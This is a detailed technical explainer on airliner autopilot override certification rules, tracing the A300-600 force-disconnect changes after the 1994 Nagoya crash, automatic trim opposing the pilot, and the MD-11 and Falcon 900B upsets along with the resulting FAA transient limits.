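The FAA has amended the circular since 2014. Change 1, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), deleted references to microwave landing systems, which American airspace no longer uses, and changed "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". It did not replace the pages on autopilot override. The web page for the current version, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), lists the circular as active but does not describe what Change 2 altered, so the 25-pound figure is certain only for the 2014 text and Change 1.

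### How Airbus changed the A300-600

Airbus introduced force disconnect on the A300-600 in stages, and the early stages did not cover go-around, the mode involved at Nagoya. The Japanese text of the accident report, on the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) website, gives the history. In March 1985, the autopilot of an A300-600 changed to altitude hold mode and the aircraft ended up out of trim. Airbus responded with Modification 7187, which the French authority approved three years later. With this modification, a pitch force of 15 kilograms (33 pounds) or more on the control wheel disengaged the autopilot in all modes except go-around and, at or below 400 feet, land track, a mode for the last part of an approach. Airbus included the modification in a service bulletin in June 1989, but the bulletin did not explain it.

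Two more incidents followed, involving an A300 at Helsinki in January 1989 and an A310 at Moscow in February 1991. Both began when the autopilot changed to go-around mode, which Airbus had excluded from force disconnect. The service bulletin of June 1993 extended force disconnect to that mode above 400 feet. China Airlines had not installed this modification on the Nagoya aircraft.

| Change | Where force on the column disengages the autopilot | Where it does not |
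|---|---|---|
| Modification 7187 (1988) | Most modes | Go-around; land track at or below 400 feet |
| Service bulletin (June 1993) | Also go-around above 400 feet | Go-around below 400 feet; land track at or below 400 feet |
| Modification 11454 (mandatory in the United States from 1997) | Every mode, at any altitude | No exceptions |

The NTSB, relying on the pilots' operating manual, gave the earlier logic's limit as 1,500 feet in the landing and go-around modes. The two descriptions agree about Nagoya, where the aircraft was in go-around mode at about 1,000 feet.

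The Moscow incident shows a drawback of making force disconnect depend on height. According to the NTSB, the crew resisted the autopilot without realising it, and the aircraft pitched up and climbed through 1,500 feet, where the force disconnect disengaged the autopilot. By then the override had left the stabilizer badly out of trim. The crew did not know the stabilizer's position, and the aircraft pitched up severely twice more before they regained control.

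After Nagoya, the French authority's directive *Autopilot overriding protection* (1994) required immediate temporary revisions to flight manuals. The FAA gave American operators 60 days from 2 November 1994 to install the 1993 modification on aircraft whose flight control computers could take it. Airbus had not yet developed a modification for the computers on another 51 American aircraft, for which the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1994) proposed a deadline of 24 months.

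In the meantime, crews had to rely on a written warning. From May 1996, the flight manual had to state that "if the pilot counteracts the AP [autopilot], the autotrim will trim against pilot input". On aircraft with the 1993 modification, this applied to land track mode and to go-around below 400 feet.

Airbus's final response was Modification 11454. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1997), it allowed the crew to disconnect the autopilot immediately by applying a counteracting force to the column, in any mode and at any altitude. The NTSB had requested this in August 1994. The FAA estimated the cost at $3,078 per aircraft, about a quarter of what it later assumed for a force sensor on a new business jet. Operators had until October 1999 to install the modification, and then had to remove the warning from the manual.

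Each of the first two changes followed an incident and covered the mode involved, but left exceptions elsewhere. Yet the incidents of 1989 and 1991 had shown that crews could oppose the autopilot without knowing which mode was active. A pilot who does not know the active mode cannot be expected to know whether pushing on the column will disengage the autopilot in that mode.

Force disconnect also needs regular testing, because crews rarely use it and it could stop working without anyone noticing. The 1997 proposal required operators to test the function after installation and at least every 18 months, at about $420 per test. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1998) extended the tests to aircraft that Airbus had built with the modification.

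The change came later for the oldest A300s. Ten years after the accident, a French directive, *Introduction of autopilot disconnection by stick force* (2004), required a modification that let crews disconnect the autopilot by manual pitch override in all phases of flight. This was meant to prevent a loss of pitch trim when the crew tried to override the autopilot. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 B2 and B4 Series Airplanes* (2005) addressed the same danger after operators reported that the pitch trim disconnected because the wiring to a lever on the autopilot's pitch torque limiter was too short. The FAA warned that losing trim during an override could result in uncontrolled flight.

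### Steering without disengaging

On some aircraft, a pilot can steer by hand without switching off the autopilot. The FAA distinguishes three such functions, but manufacturers and pilots often call more than one of them "control wheel steering".

| Function | What the pilot does | What the autopilot does meanwhile | After the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control wheel steering | Moves the normal controls | Moves the control surfaces as the pilot commands | Stays in the steering mode |
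| Touch control steering | Holds down a button and flies by hand | Keeps its modes, with its servos disconnected | Resumes the same modes from the new attitude |
| Supervisory override | Overpowers the servo by force | Stays engaged in its selected modes | Resumes the same modes |
| Force disconnect | Pushes harder than the threshold | Disengages, with a warning | Stays off |

In control wheel steering, the pilot controls the flight path and the autopilot only provides the mechanism that moves the surfaces. The autopilot gives no commands of its own, except perhaps to the automatic trim. The FAA suggests typical limits of 35 degrees of bank, 20 degrees nose-up and 10 degrees nose-down. Touch control steering, common on business and commuter aircraft, takes the servos out of the control loop while the pilot holds a button.

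Supervisory override, which Airbus had provided on the A300-600, is the function closest to what happened at Nagoya. The current rule does not prohibit it, but because the autopilot stays engaged, the manufacturer has to show that neither applying the override nor releasing it creates a potential hazard.

Pilots can develop conflicting habits from these functions. A pilot who has used supervisory override learns that pushing on the column is a normal way to adjust the flight path and that the autopilot will resume afterwards. On an aircraft with force disconnect, the same push may leave the pilot flying by hand.

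To prevent one source of confusion, the FAA advises that force on the controls should not switch an engaged autopilot into control wheel steering, except while the autopilot is capturing an altitude or a radio course. In that case, when the pilot lets go, the autopilot should return to the capture mode or hold the current track or heading.

One of the FAA's conditions for control wheel steering closely matches the start of the Nagoya conflict. A manufacturer seeking approval to use this function for take-off and landing should show that reasonable mishandling is not hazardous. The FAA's example is engaging the autopilot while the pilot is holding the elevators or ailerons out of trim. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the first officer was already holding the elevators 3.5 degrees nose-down when the Nagoya autopilots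 engaged. The circular states this condition only for control wheel steering, so other autopilots have to satisfy the general ban on potential hazards instead.

### The quick disengagement button

Even with force disconnect, the button on the control wheel remains the normal way to switch off the autopilot. The FAA advises that pilots should be able to find it without looking and press it without changing their grip, and that pressing it should not move the wheel.

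The FAA also asks designers to consider whether a pilot can still reach the button when the wheel is far from its normal position or under heavy force, and whether the pilot might have to use the other hand. A pilot overriding the autopilot by pushing hard on the column may have to let go with one hand to switch it off.

The FAA warns that pilots moving between aircraft types have confused the autothrust disconnect button, on the thrust levers, with the button that selects take-off or go-around mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the Nagoya first officer might have made a similar mistake, pulling the go lever thinking it was the autothrust disconnect button, though he might also have moved it accidentally while adjusting thrust.

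Paragraph (b) of the rule requires the manufacturer to assess the effects of a button failure. The assessment follows section 25.1309, the general rule on system safety, which requires failures with more serious effects to be less likely. The old autopilot rule had no such paragraph.

The FAA expects the assessment to cover failure of the disengagement button during an approach, when the crew has little time to find another solution. If the assessment shows a need for another way to disengage the autopilot, the manufacturer has to consider whether the alternative is independent of the button, whether each pilot can easily reach it and whether it might have failed unnoticed. As alternatives, the FAA has accepted switching off the engagement control, using the disengagement bar on the mode panel or pressing the trim switch on the control wheel, but it does not accept pulling a circuit breaker.

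At Nagoya, a pilot probably pressed the trim switch three times while the autopilots were engaged. The NTSB noted that on the A300 this switch disengaged the autopilot in most modes but did nothing in the landing and go-around modes. If the switch had worked in every mode, the first press, about two seconds after engagement, would have disengaged the autopilots.

The current circular still allows a designer to inhibit the trim switch while the autopilot is engaged, so that it cannot disturb the flight path, instead of letting it disengage the autopilot. Inhibiting the switch prevents an accidental trim change, but it also means that a pilot who does not realise the autopilot is on cannot disengage it by trimming. A manufacturer that inhibits the switch could not also count it as the alternative way to disengage the autopilot if the button fails.

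Some aircraft might be safe to land with the autopilot still engaged and the pilot overriding it all the way to the runway. If the assessment relies on this, the FAA says the manufacturer should demonstrate it in flight. The possibility of such a landing is one practical reason the FAA decided not to prohibit override, which it regarded as a possible last resort. A ban would have left the pilot with no option after the disconnect button failed, and it would not have stopped a pilot from pushing by reflex.

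### Testing with progressively faster force

The 1968 circular allowed manufacturers of most airliners to rely on the disconnect button without testing an override. The current circular recommends a flight evaluation. A test pilot applies force to the column, or its equivalent, in each axis where the autopilot is meant to disengage. The pilot then repeats the test, increasing the force faster each time, while engineers assess how the system behaves.

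The speed of the push probably matters because the autopilot needs time to react. With a slow push, the force crosses the threshold gradually, and the autopilot can disengage before the pilot has moved the controls far. If the push is sudden, the pilot may already be commanding a large manoeuvre when the autopilot disengages. A design that works well when a pilot leans on the column could still behave badly in a rapid and forceful override, such as the FAA's example of a pilot responding to a collision warning.

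The evaluation covers both the push on the controls and their release. It should account for speed and altitude, which affect how strongly the aircraft responds, and for the aircraft's configuration in different phases of flight. If engaging several autopilots raises the override force, the manufacturer should test that condition too. In normal conditions, disengaging the autopilot must cause no more than a minor disturbance.

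The FAA does not specify how quickly the force should build up, how many times to repeat the test or how hard the pilot should eventually push, so the manufacturer and the authority have to settle these details for each aircraft. Because the test pilot has been told to push, the test can show that the autopilot disengages at the chosen threshold, but not that a confused crew would push hard enough to reach it.

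A separate test covers forces below the threshold for disengaging the autopilot, where the main concern is the trim. To override autothrust, the pilot moves the thrust levers with one hand while controlling the aircraft with the other. The override must not create a potential hazard, either while it lasts or after the pilot releases the levers. Autothrust may remain engaged throughout if it is safe to do so. If it disengages, the evaluation should cover whether the alert makes the crew aware of it.

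## When the autopilot stays engaged and trims against the pilot

An autopilot that stays engaged during an override continues to command what its active mode requires. If it also controls the stabilizer, the automatic trim can gradually counteract the pilot's elevator input. Paragraph (l) of section 25.1329 addresses this problem. In its 2004 proposal, the FAA called the result a "jackknife", in which the stabilizer and elevator aerodynamically oppose each other. The aircraft may fly normally while the pilot keeps pushing, then go out of control when the pilot lets go.

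### How automatic trim comes to oppose the pilot

An autopilot controls pitch by comparing the actual pitch with the pitch its mode requires and moving the elevator to reduce the difference. If the elevator command persists, the automatic trim moves the stabilizer to take over the load from the elevator.

During an override, the pilot creates the difference. The pilot pushes, the nose drops below the mode's target pitch, and the autopilot computes a nose-up correction. It cannot make the correction with the elevator because the pilot is holding it the other way, so the nose-up command persists and the trim tilts the stabilizer nose-up. The pilot then has to push further to hold the same path, which maintains the difference, and the stabilizer keeps moving until it reaches its limit or something stops it.

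Every component in this loop can be working as designed. At Nagoya, the stabilizer followed the autopilot's nose-up command even though the elevator was deflected nose-down. A trim system that followed the elevator's actual position would have moved the stabilizer the other way and helped the pilot. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reported that Japanese investigators found design deficiencies in the flight-control computer system, as well as pilot error and poor training.

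The autopilots stayed engaged for about half a minute, partly because the pilots seem to have tried to change the mode instead of disengaging them. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the pilots wanted land mode, which would have taken the aircraft back to the glide path. On the A300-600, pressing the land mode button did not cancel go-around mode. Pilots first had to select different lateral and vertical modes, which was unusual so late in an approach. The first officer did not tell the captain that the mode had not changed.

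### The pitching-moment balance

In steady flight, the moments that pitch the nose up and down cancel out. Engineers divide each moment by the dynamic pressure of the air, the wing area and the wing chord, which removes most of the effect of speed. A simplified form of the balance is:

m₀ − Aα − Si − Eδ = 0

The symbols mean the following:

- m₀ is the nose-up moment that does not depend on the three angles below. It includes the effect of the engines, which hang below the wing on the A300 and pitch the nose up when thrust rises.
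- α is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.
- i is the stabilizer angle. A more negative angle pitches the nose up.
- δ is the elevator angle relative to the stabilizer, positive when it pitches the nose down.
- A, S and E are positive constants that give the nose-down moment for each degree of α, i and δ.

Suppose the trim changes the stabilizer angle by Δi, and the pilot wants to keep the same angle of attack at the same thrust. The first two terms then stay constant, so the changes in the other two must cancel:

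SΔi + EΔδ = 0, which gives Δδ = −kΔi, where k = S/E

The ratio k is the number of degrees of elevator needed to cancel one degree of stabilizer movement. It is roughly constant for a given aircraft and flap setting, so the elevator the pilot needs grows in proportion to how far the stabilizer has moved.

The elevator also has a mechanical stop. If the stop is at an angle D and the elevator starts at δ₀, the pilot can cancel at most (D − δ₀)/k degrees of stabilizer movement. Any moment that the elevator does not cancel changes the angle of attack:

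Δα = −(SΔi + EΔδ)/A

When the stabilizer moves nose-up, Δi is negative and the angle of attack rises. A stable aircraft settles at a higher angle of attack and a lower speed, unless the wing stalls first.

### The angles recorded at Nagoya

The commission did not give a value for k. The whole tail surface has about three times the area of the elevators, but k is probably less than three because deflecting the elevator also changes the air pressure on the surface in front of it. The calculations here use k = 2 for illustration, which is not a measured value for the A300-600.

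Before the first officer triggered the go lever, the aircraft was on the glide path with the stabilizer at −5.3° and the elevator almost neutral. The last column of the table below shows the elevator angle that would have kept the same balance at the later stabilizer angles, with the same thrust.

| Time from autopilot engagement | Stabilizer | Elevator, nose-down | Elevator needed if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
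| Before the go lever | −5.3° | 0° to 1° | 0° to 1° |
| 0 seconds | −5.3° | 3.5° | 0° to 1° |
| 19 seconds | −12.3° | 8.5° | 14° to 15° |
| 39 seconds | −12.3° | 9.9° | 14° to 15° |

When the autopilots engaged, the first officer was already applying more nose-down elevator than the original balance required. The stabilizer began to move two seconds later and travelled 7.0° in 17 seconds. At the illustrative ratio, he needed another 14° of elevator to cancel that movement, and after 19 seconds he was about 6° short.

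This shortfall does not depend on k being exactly 2, because at 39 seconds the elevator was insufficient for any k above about 1.4. The recorded flight path suggests that the real value was at least close to that. On the glide path, the nose was about 4° above the horizon and the aircraft was descending at 3°, so the angle of attack was about 7°. By 39 seconds the angle of attack had passed 11.5°, although thrust was slightly lower than on the glide path. Some nose-up moment must therefore have remained uncancelled.

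For the first few seconds, the first officer could hardly have seen the problem in the aircraft's behaviour. His push cancelled the effect of the stabilizer, and the aircraft continued level. He then reduced thrust, which also lowered the nose, and the aircraft began to descend eight seconds after the autopilots engaged. The nose dropped to 1.2° above the horizon and began to rise again at 12 seconds. If the stabilizer moved at a steady rate, it was more than halfway through its travel by then.

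Disengaging the autopilots at 31 seconds stopped the automatic trimming but left the aircraft out of trim. The commission found that the column then moved a little more freely, and the first officer briefly lowered the nose. A few seconds later he relaxed his push slightly, and the nose rose. The commission judged that if he had continued the approach that far out of trim, the angle of attack would eventually have triggered the automatic thrust increase anyway.

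That increase raised m₀ when the pilots had little elevator left to balance it. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, but the aircraft began to climb. If the elevator's nose-down limit were 15°, again an illustrative figure, full elevator could cancel 7.5° of stabilizer from neutral. The stabilizer had moved 7.0°, so restoring the original balance would have taken nearly a full push, leaving almost no elevator to counter the extra thrust.

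### Why a gentle push can be worse than a hard one

On an aircraft with a force disconnect, a hard push disengages the autopilot before the stabilizer has moved far. A gentle push may stay below the disconnect threshold, so the trim can keep running. The danger then depends mainly on how long the push lasts. At Nagoya, the stabilizer moved at an average of 0.41° a second, which gives the following figures for pushes of different lengths.

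| Length of push | Stabilizer movement | Elevator needed to cancel it if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.8° | 1.6° |
| 5 seconds | 2.1° | 4.1° |
| 10 seconds | 4.1° | 8.2° |
| 17 seconds | 7.0° | 14.0° |

A pilot who starts with a gentle push usually has to push harder as the stabilizer moves, because holding the same path takes more elevator. The force may eventually exceed the threshold and disconnect the autopilot as designed, but too late to keep the aircraft from being well out of trim. The disengagement warning might also startle the pilot into relaxing the push.

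The growing force is a warning, but only the pilot who is pushing can feel it. According to the commission, the Nagoya first officer must have felt an abnormally strong resistance, but he did not report it when the captain told him to push more. By the time the captain took the controls and could feel it himself, the stabilizer had been near its limit for almost half a minute.

A hard input can upset the aircraft within moments, whereas the trim problem can build up while the flight path still looks normal. In one of the two MD-11 upsets, in July 1996 near Westerly, Rhode Island, the captain began pulling on the column and disconnected the autopilot. The FAA's proposal records an immediate upset of 2.3 g, followed by further oscillations and four injuries. The rule addresses such abrupt manoeuvres mainly by limiting the transient at disengagement.

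### The accepted remedies and their flight tests

Paragraph (l) still applies when a manufacturer fits a force disconnect. In a note to its proposal, the FAA applied the paragraph to overrides that never disengage the autopilot and to the state the aircraft reaches before an automatic disengagement. A separate paragraph, (d), limits the transient when the autopilot disengages. A manufacturer therefore has to consider what the trim does before the pilot's force reaches the disconnect threshold, as well as what happens once it does.

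The most direct remedy is to stop the trim during an override. If the stabilizer does not move, Δi stays at zero and the pilot has nothing extra to cancel. The FAA's circular does not require the trim to stop completely. In its example, the trim should not oppose the pilot so far that the aircraft would move unacceptably when the autopilot disengaged, so a designer might allow a small amount of trim movement.

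To stop the trim, the system has to detect a push too weak to disengage the autopilot. It could use a lower force threshold, or compare the elevator position the autopilot commands with the actual one. A false detection would leave the autopilot holding the elevator deflected without help from the stabilizer. The circular gives inoperative automatic trim as an example of a condition that could lead to an abrupt pitch change when the autopilot disengages.

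In the flight test for this remedy, the pilot applies too little force to disengage the autopilot and checks that the trim behaves acceptably. The FAA does not specify how long the pilot should apply the force, which is a significant omission because a trim system could pass a five-second test but become dangerous after 15 seconds.

Disengaging the autopilot also stops the automatic trim but leaves the stabilizer where it is, so how well this protects the aircraft depends on how early it happens. The test in which force is applied progressively faster shows how the aircraft behaves when a pilot exceeds the threshold. It cannot replace the trim test, in which the pilot deliberately stays below that threshold.

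If force on the controls cannot disengage the autopilot, the manufacturer may rely on an alert and a crew procedure. For this design, the circular recommends a longer test, in which the pilot deliberately overrides the autopilot for "an extended period of time" and then presses the quick disengagement button. Engineers assess the resulting transient and whether any alert was effective and early enough. Of the tests, this one most closely resembles the Nagoya sequence, in which a long push ended with a pilot disengaging the autopilots.

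An alert is a weaker remedy, because the trim can keep running while the crew works out what the alert means. At the Nagoya rate, five seconds of hesitation would add about 2° of stabilizer movement. The crew also has to retrim after disengaging the autopilot. At Nagoya, 22 seconds passed between the first officer disengaging it and the first recorded use of the trim switch. The captain then trimmed nose-down only in short bursts, which recovered 1.4° of the 7.0° in about eight seconds. The commission concluded that he was unaware of the stabilizer's position. An adequate procedure would therefore have to tell the crew to retrim, and the crew would have to understand why.

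The FAA's circular mentions an alert and crew procedure for limiting the transient when the pilot's force disengages the autopilot, but not for a sustained push too light to disengage it. A manufacturer that fits a force disconnect could still propose an alert for the lighter push, but would have to justify it without relying on the circular.

In 2007, EASA accepted a proposal from the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority to add a note to the guidance on testing autopilot override. Under the note, a pilot whose aircraft has settled onto the final approach must have no way to alter its path while the autopilot is engaged, except by starting an automatic go-around. The text came from the European code for low-visibility operations. It appears to rule out supervisory override on that part of the approach, because a pilot's force would have to either disengage the autopilot or leave the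 path unchanged. The note would not clearly have covered Nagoya, where the autopilots engaged in go-around mode with the aircraft already above the glide path.

### "Potential hazard" and "unsafe condition"

The joint working group had proposed that an override must not create an "unsafe condition". The FAA changed this to "potential hazard" for two reasons. First, under part 39 of its regulations, an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design is the basis for an airworthiness directive. The FAA thought a term with such wide implications was inappropriate for one specific type of hazard. Second, section 21.21 already prohibited certifying aircraft with unsafe design features, so the group's wording would have repeated it.

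The FAA did not fully define the new term "potential hazard", because it could not foresee every dangerous state in future designs. It described a potential hazard as anything that could significantly reduce safety margins or invalidate an assumption in the manufacturer's system safety assessment. The hazard may arise only later, if another event happens during the override, such as the autopilot disengaging, the pilot abruptly releasing the controls, or a further failure.

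The manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance under either wording, but "potential hazard" changes what it has to show. Under the working group's text, a manufacturer could have argued that an aircraft with its stabilizer and elevator opposed was safe as long as the pilot could hold it. That argument might have seemed reasonable ten seconds after the Nagoya autopilots engaged, when the aircraft was descending as the first officer wanted. Under the FAA's text, the manufacturer also has to show what would happen if the pilot let go. At 19 seconds, the first officer was holding 8.5° of nose-down elevator. At the illustrative ratio, returning it to neutral would have had the same effect as adding another 4° of nose-up stabilizer.

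Every override ends with the pilot letting go or the autopilot disengaging, so the manufacturer cannot dismiss this event as improbable. But the FAA did not specify which further failures to consider or how likely they had to be, so that part of the burden is open to negotiation.

The FAA also proposed that manufacturers evaluate compliance with paragraph (l) under normal conditions, which exclude existing failures and severe weather. Yet one of the FAA's reasons for allowing overrides was that they might be a crew's last resort after a failure. A manufacturer could show that overriding a working autopilot is safe without showing the same for an override after a failure. Other paragraphs reduce this gap, particularly the one requiring an assessment of what happens if the autopilot does not disengage on command.

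Europe kept the working group's wording. Paragraph (l) of EASA's proposal prohibited the autopilot from creating "an unsafe condition" when the crew applies an override force, and the draft final rule of October 2007, published two months before adoption, left it unchanged. None of the 28 comments EASA received asked to change the paragraph's wording. The FAA asked for the guidance on forces below the disengagement threshold to refer explicitly to paragraph (l), but EASA replied that it already did.

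The FAA considered the two texts equivalent, although its explanation of "potential hazard" gives American authorities a clearer basis for asking what happens after the override. The difference would matter most if a manufacturer insisted that only the aircraft's state during the override counted. A European authority could answer that a state that becomes dangerous as soon as the pilot lets go is already unsafe, which is a sensible reading of the European rule but not one its wording clearly requires.

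### Overriding autothrust

Paragraph (m) applies the same prohibition to autothrust and adds that the crew must be able to move the thrust levers "without requiring excessive force" during autothrust operation. Paragraph (l) has no equivalent requirement, so the rule does not guarantee that pilots can overpower the autopilot.

The FAA gave two reasons why a crew might need to override the autothrust. The crew may have to change thrust immediately, without first disengaging the autothrust, or the normal disengagement controls may have failed, leaving an override as the only way to control thrust manually. The second reason supports a right to override more strongly than anything in paragraph (l), because it makes the pilot's strength a backup for a failed switch.

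Autothrust also poses different hazards. It does not move the stabilizer, but on an aircraft with engines below the wing, a sudden thrust change can pitch the nose up or down. The FAA cited this kind of rapid and unexpected pitch change as an example of a potential hazard, along with an uncontrolled increase or decrease in thrust. The Boeing 747 accident at Tahiti, in which a thrust lever slipped from the pilot's hand, shows why the pilot's release of the lever matters as much as the override.

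If an override disengages the autothrust, the design must also prevent accidental disengagement. The FAA recommends testing the override in various phases of flight. Europe's paragraph (m) has the same requirement on lever force, but EASA again kept the term "unsafe condition" for the autothrust's response.

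## Limiting the disturbance when the autopilot lets go

At Nagoya, the first officer's push could not disengage the autopilots, which kept trimming in the opposite direction. When an override does disengage the autopilot, the resistance the pilot was pushing or pulling against disappears, and the same force can pitch the aircraft abruptly enough to injure people in the cabin. This happened on two McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliners, in 1996 and 1997, and on a Greek government business jet in 1999.

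The MD-11's elevator has four sections. An engaged autopilot drives one of them, and the other three follow through mechanical linkages. If a pilot pulls on the column, those three tend to move with it while the autopilot holds its section back. A monitor compares the section's actual position with the position the autopilot commanded, and disengages the autopilot if they differ by four degrees for a second. According to a judgment on the Courts of Japan website, a pilot has to apply at least 50 pounds of force to the column to trigger the monitor.

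According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *航空事故調査報告書* (1999), the official report on the second MD-11 accident, McDonnell Douglas told Japanese investigators that this was a backup in case the autopilot ran away or the disengagement button failed, not a normal way to disengage. The company believed that pilots should never apply force to the controls with the autopilot engaged.

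### Westerly, Rhode Island, July 1996

On 13 July 1996, American Airlines Flight 107 from London was descending in smooth air to 24,000 feet with the autopilot engaged. As the aircraft neared 25,000 feet, the captain became concerned that it would not level off in time. He told the first officer to slow the descent, and the first officer turned a thumbwheel on the autopilot panel. Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary NYC96LA148*, which reproduces the NTSB's brief, explains that this made matters worse because each turn of the wheel interrupted the automatic level-off, and the autopilot waited two seconds before trying again. The flight recorder showed seven turns.

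The captain took over and pulled on the column harder than he would have needed to move the elevators with the autopilot off, though the brief gives no figure for the force. While still pulling, he disengaged the autopilot. The elevator section it had been driving moved to join the other three, and the resistance on the column disappeared. The load reached 2.28 g, where 1 g is level flight. The autopilot would have used no more than 0.2 g to level off.

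A passenger in the rear lavatory broke an ankle, and another passenger and two flight attendants had minor injuries. The NTSB blamed the manufacturer for giving too little information about the hazard in its manuals, the crew for not understanding the hazard, and the captain for overpowering the autopilot and then disengaging it while still pulling. Pilots learn to disengage the autopilot, and he eventually did, but after applying force instead of before. McDonnell Douglas staff told the NTSB that a pilot in that position would find it extremely difficult not to move the elevator further.

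The manual advised against overpowering the autopilot, but only under the heading "Severe Turbulence and/or Heavy Rain Ingestion". The company added a general warning in December 1997, after the NTSB asked whether the advice should apply to all conditions.

### Japan Airlines Flight 706, June 1997

By then the second accident had happened. On 8 June 1997, Flight 706 from Hong Kong was descending towards Nagoya with 180 people on board. The captain had set the autopilot to hold 350 knots, 15 knots below the maximum operating speed. At about 17,000 feet the tailwind weakened sharply and the airspeed began to rise. The autopilot was slow to correct this because it used a smoothed airspeed signal that lagged behind the rapid change in wind, and because in the selected mode it could vary the vertical load by only 0.07 g.

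The commission's analysis, on the Japan Transport Safety Board website, gives the following sequence.

| Time after 19:48 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Speed passes 350 knots; the force on the captain's column starts to rise |
| 21 seconds | The speed brakes begin to extend |
| 24 seconds | Speed passes the 365-knot limit |
| 25 to 26 seconds | The pull reaches 25 pounds, the most the recorder can register |
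| 26 seconds | The recorder shows the autopilot off; the load reaches +2.8 g |
| 28 seconds | The load falls to −0.5 g |
| 41 seconds | The crew has re-engaged an autopilot, and the motion is dying down |

The commission concluded that the captain was pulling back on the controls to slow the aircraft. To keep the load within its limit, the autopilot moved its elevator section the other way, and for about eight seconds the aircraft hardly responded. When the autopilot disengaged, all four sections moved nose-up together. The autopilot also stopped counteracting the nose-up pitch from the speed brakes.

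The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) states that the captain was applying about 50 pounds of force when the autopilot disengaged. The recorder could not have measured this force, so the figure presumably comes from the force needed to trigger the monitor.

The aircraft then pitched up and down five times in 15 seconds. The commission suspected a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's attempts to steady the aircraft keep it oscillating. It estimated 0.2 seconds for the pilot to react, another 0.2 for the elevator to begin moving, and 1.5 for the pitch to respond. Each correction therefore took effect after about 1.9 seconds, while each oscillation lasted about three. By the time a nose-down correction worked, the nose was often already coming down. The recommended recovery on the MD-11 was to relax the grip on the column or, if necessary, let go.

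The pilots felt smaller loads than people in the rear galley. The commission calculated a peak of +2.5 g and no negative loads in the cockpit, while the rear galley went from +3.2 g to about −0.8 g. The commission counted 12 people injured, the NTSB 13 and the court 14, including a flight attendant who died in February 1999, 20 months after the accident. All the seriously injured were out of their seats or working in the galley. The commission believed that seat belts would have prevented the serious injuries.

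It recommended that the FAA have Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, consider redesigning the autopilot so that its disengagement after an override would not abruptly change the aircraft's attitude.

### The captain's trial

Prosecutors in Nagoya indicted the captain on 14 May 2002, according to an *Aviation Week* report reposted on a pilots' forum (ORAC, 2002, *JAL Captain Indicted In Fatal Pitchup*). They accused him of professional negligence and asked for 18 months' imprisonment.

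The captain denied pulling on the column and said he knew that overriding the autopilot would be pointless. The cockpit voice recorder had kept running after landing and erased the relevant half-hour, so it could not be used to settle the matter. There was also some evidence for a fault. In March 1998 the same monitor disengaged the autopilot on the same aircraft twice, when nobody was overriding it.

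The district court rejected the fault explanation, mainly because the section driven by the autopilot had been moving against the other three just before the disengagement. It found that the captain had deliberately pulled with at least 50 pounds of force, but accepted that he might have applied the lighter force a few seconds earlier by accident, by leaning on the wheel to reach the autopilot panel. The commission had treated the whole pull as an attempt to slow down.

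The court nevertheless acquitted him in 2004. It found that he knew he should not override the autopilot and could have foreseen that the nose would rise, but could not have foreseen that this would directly cause injuries. Japan Airlines' manuals warned that an override could lead to overcontrol, in which a pilot's excessive inputs move the aircraft more than intended. The court took this warning to concern high altitude, meaning at least 25,000 feet, and he was at about 17,000. The court also doubted that his inputs alone had caused the repeated pitching.

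The Nagoya High Court upheld the acquittal in January 2007. ALPA Japan, the Japanese pilots' association, says in *日本航空 706 便（MD-11 型機）事故* that the court considered technical material that was not in the accident report. In *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014), the association also disputes the commission's technical case against the captain.

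### The Falcon 900B near Bucharest, September 1999

The worst of the three upsets involved a Dassault Falcon 900B carrying a Greek government delegation to Bucharest on 14 September 1999. Romanian investigators found that the crew had overridden the autopilot in pitch during the descent. The artificial feel unit, which makes the column heavier at high speed, had failed in its low-speed setting, so a given pull moved the elevator much further than it should have.

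The autopilot disengaged near 15,000 feet. In the next 24 seconds the aircraft went through ten pitch oscillations, with loads between +4.7 g and −3.26 g. The crew landed the aircraft, but seven of the 13 people on board died. The investigators attributed the accident to the override, the crew's inputs afterwards, their poor assessment of the feel-unit warning, and to unfastened seat belts.

### What the NTSB asked for

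Four months before the Falcon accident, the NTSB had written to the FAA about the two MD-11s, calling a design that allowed such upsets "not acceptable". In Recommendation A-99-43, it asked the FAA to require all new transport autopilots to prevent upsets when pilots make manual inputs. In two companion recommendations, it asked the FAA to have the MD-11 modified and to review every existing design.

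The NTSB believed an autopilot that disengaged whenever the pilot applied force would have prevented both upsets. The MD-11's autopilot did disengage under force, but its threshold was about twice the 25 pounds that the FAA's later circular gives as a significant force on some aircraft. A high threshold lets the pilot build up a large input before the autopilot disengages. At Westerly, the captain disengaged the autopilot himself, so the threshold alone doesn't explain that upset, but a lower one might have disengaged the autopilot before he had pulled so hard.

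### Minor and significant transients

The 2006 rule addresses A-99-43 by limiting the size of the transient instead of prohibiting upsets outright. Under paragraph (c), engaging the flight guidance system, or switching a mode or sensor, may cause no more than a minor transient. Paragraph (d) sets the same limit for disengagement in normal conditions. Paragraph (e) allows up to a significant transient when an automatic control function disengages in rare normal or non-normal conditions.

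Paragraph (n) defines the two grades of transient. A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins and is well within the crew's ability to handle. It may slightly increase their workload or cause some physical discomfort in the cabin. A significant transient may significantly reduce safety margins and cause physical distress, "possibly including non-fatal injuries". The crew must still be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength, and without exceeding the rule's limits on control forces. Recovery must not require accelerations or attitudes that could further endanger anyone on board, whether or not they are wearing a seat belt.

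The FAA based these grades on its existing classification of system failures. A minor transient corresponds to a minor failure condition and a significant one to a major failure condition. Anything worse corresponds to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition.

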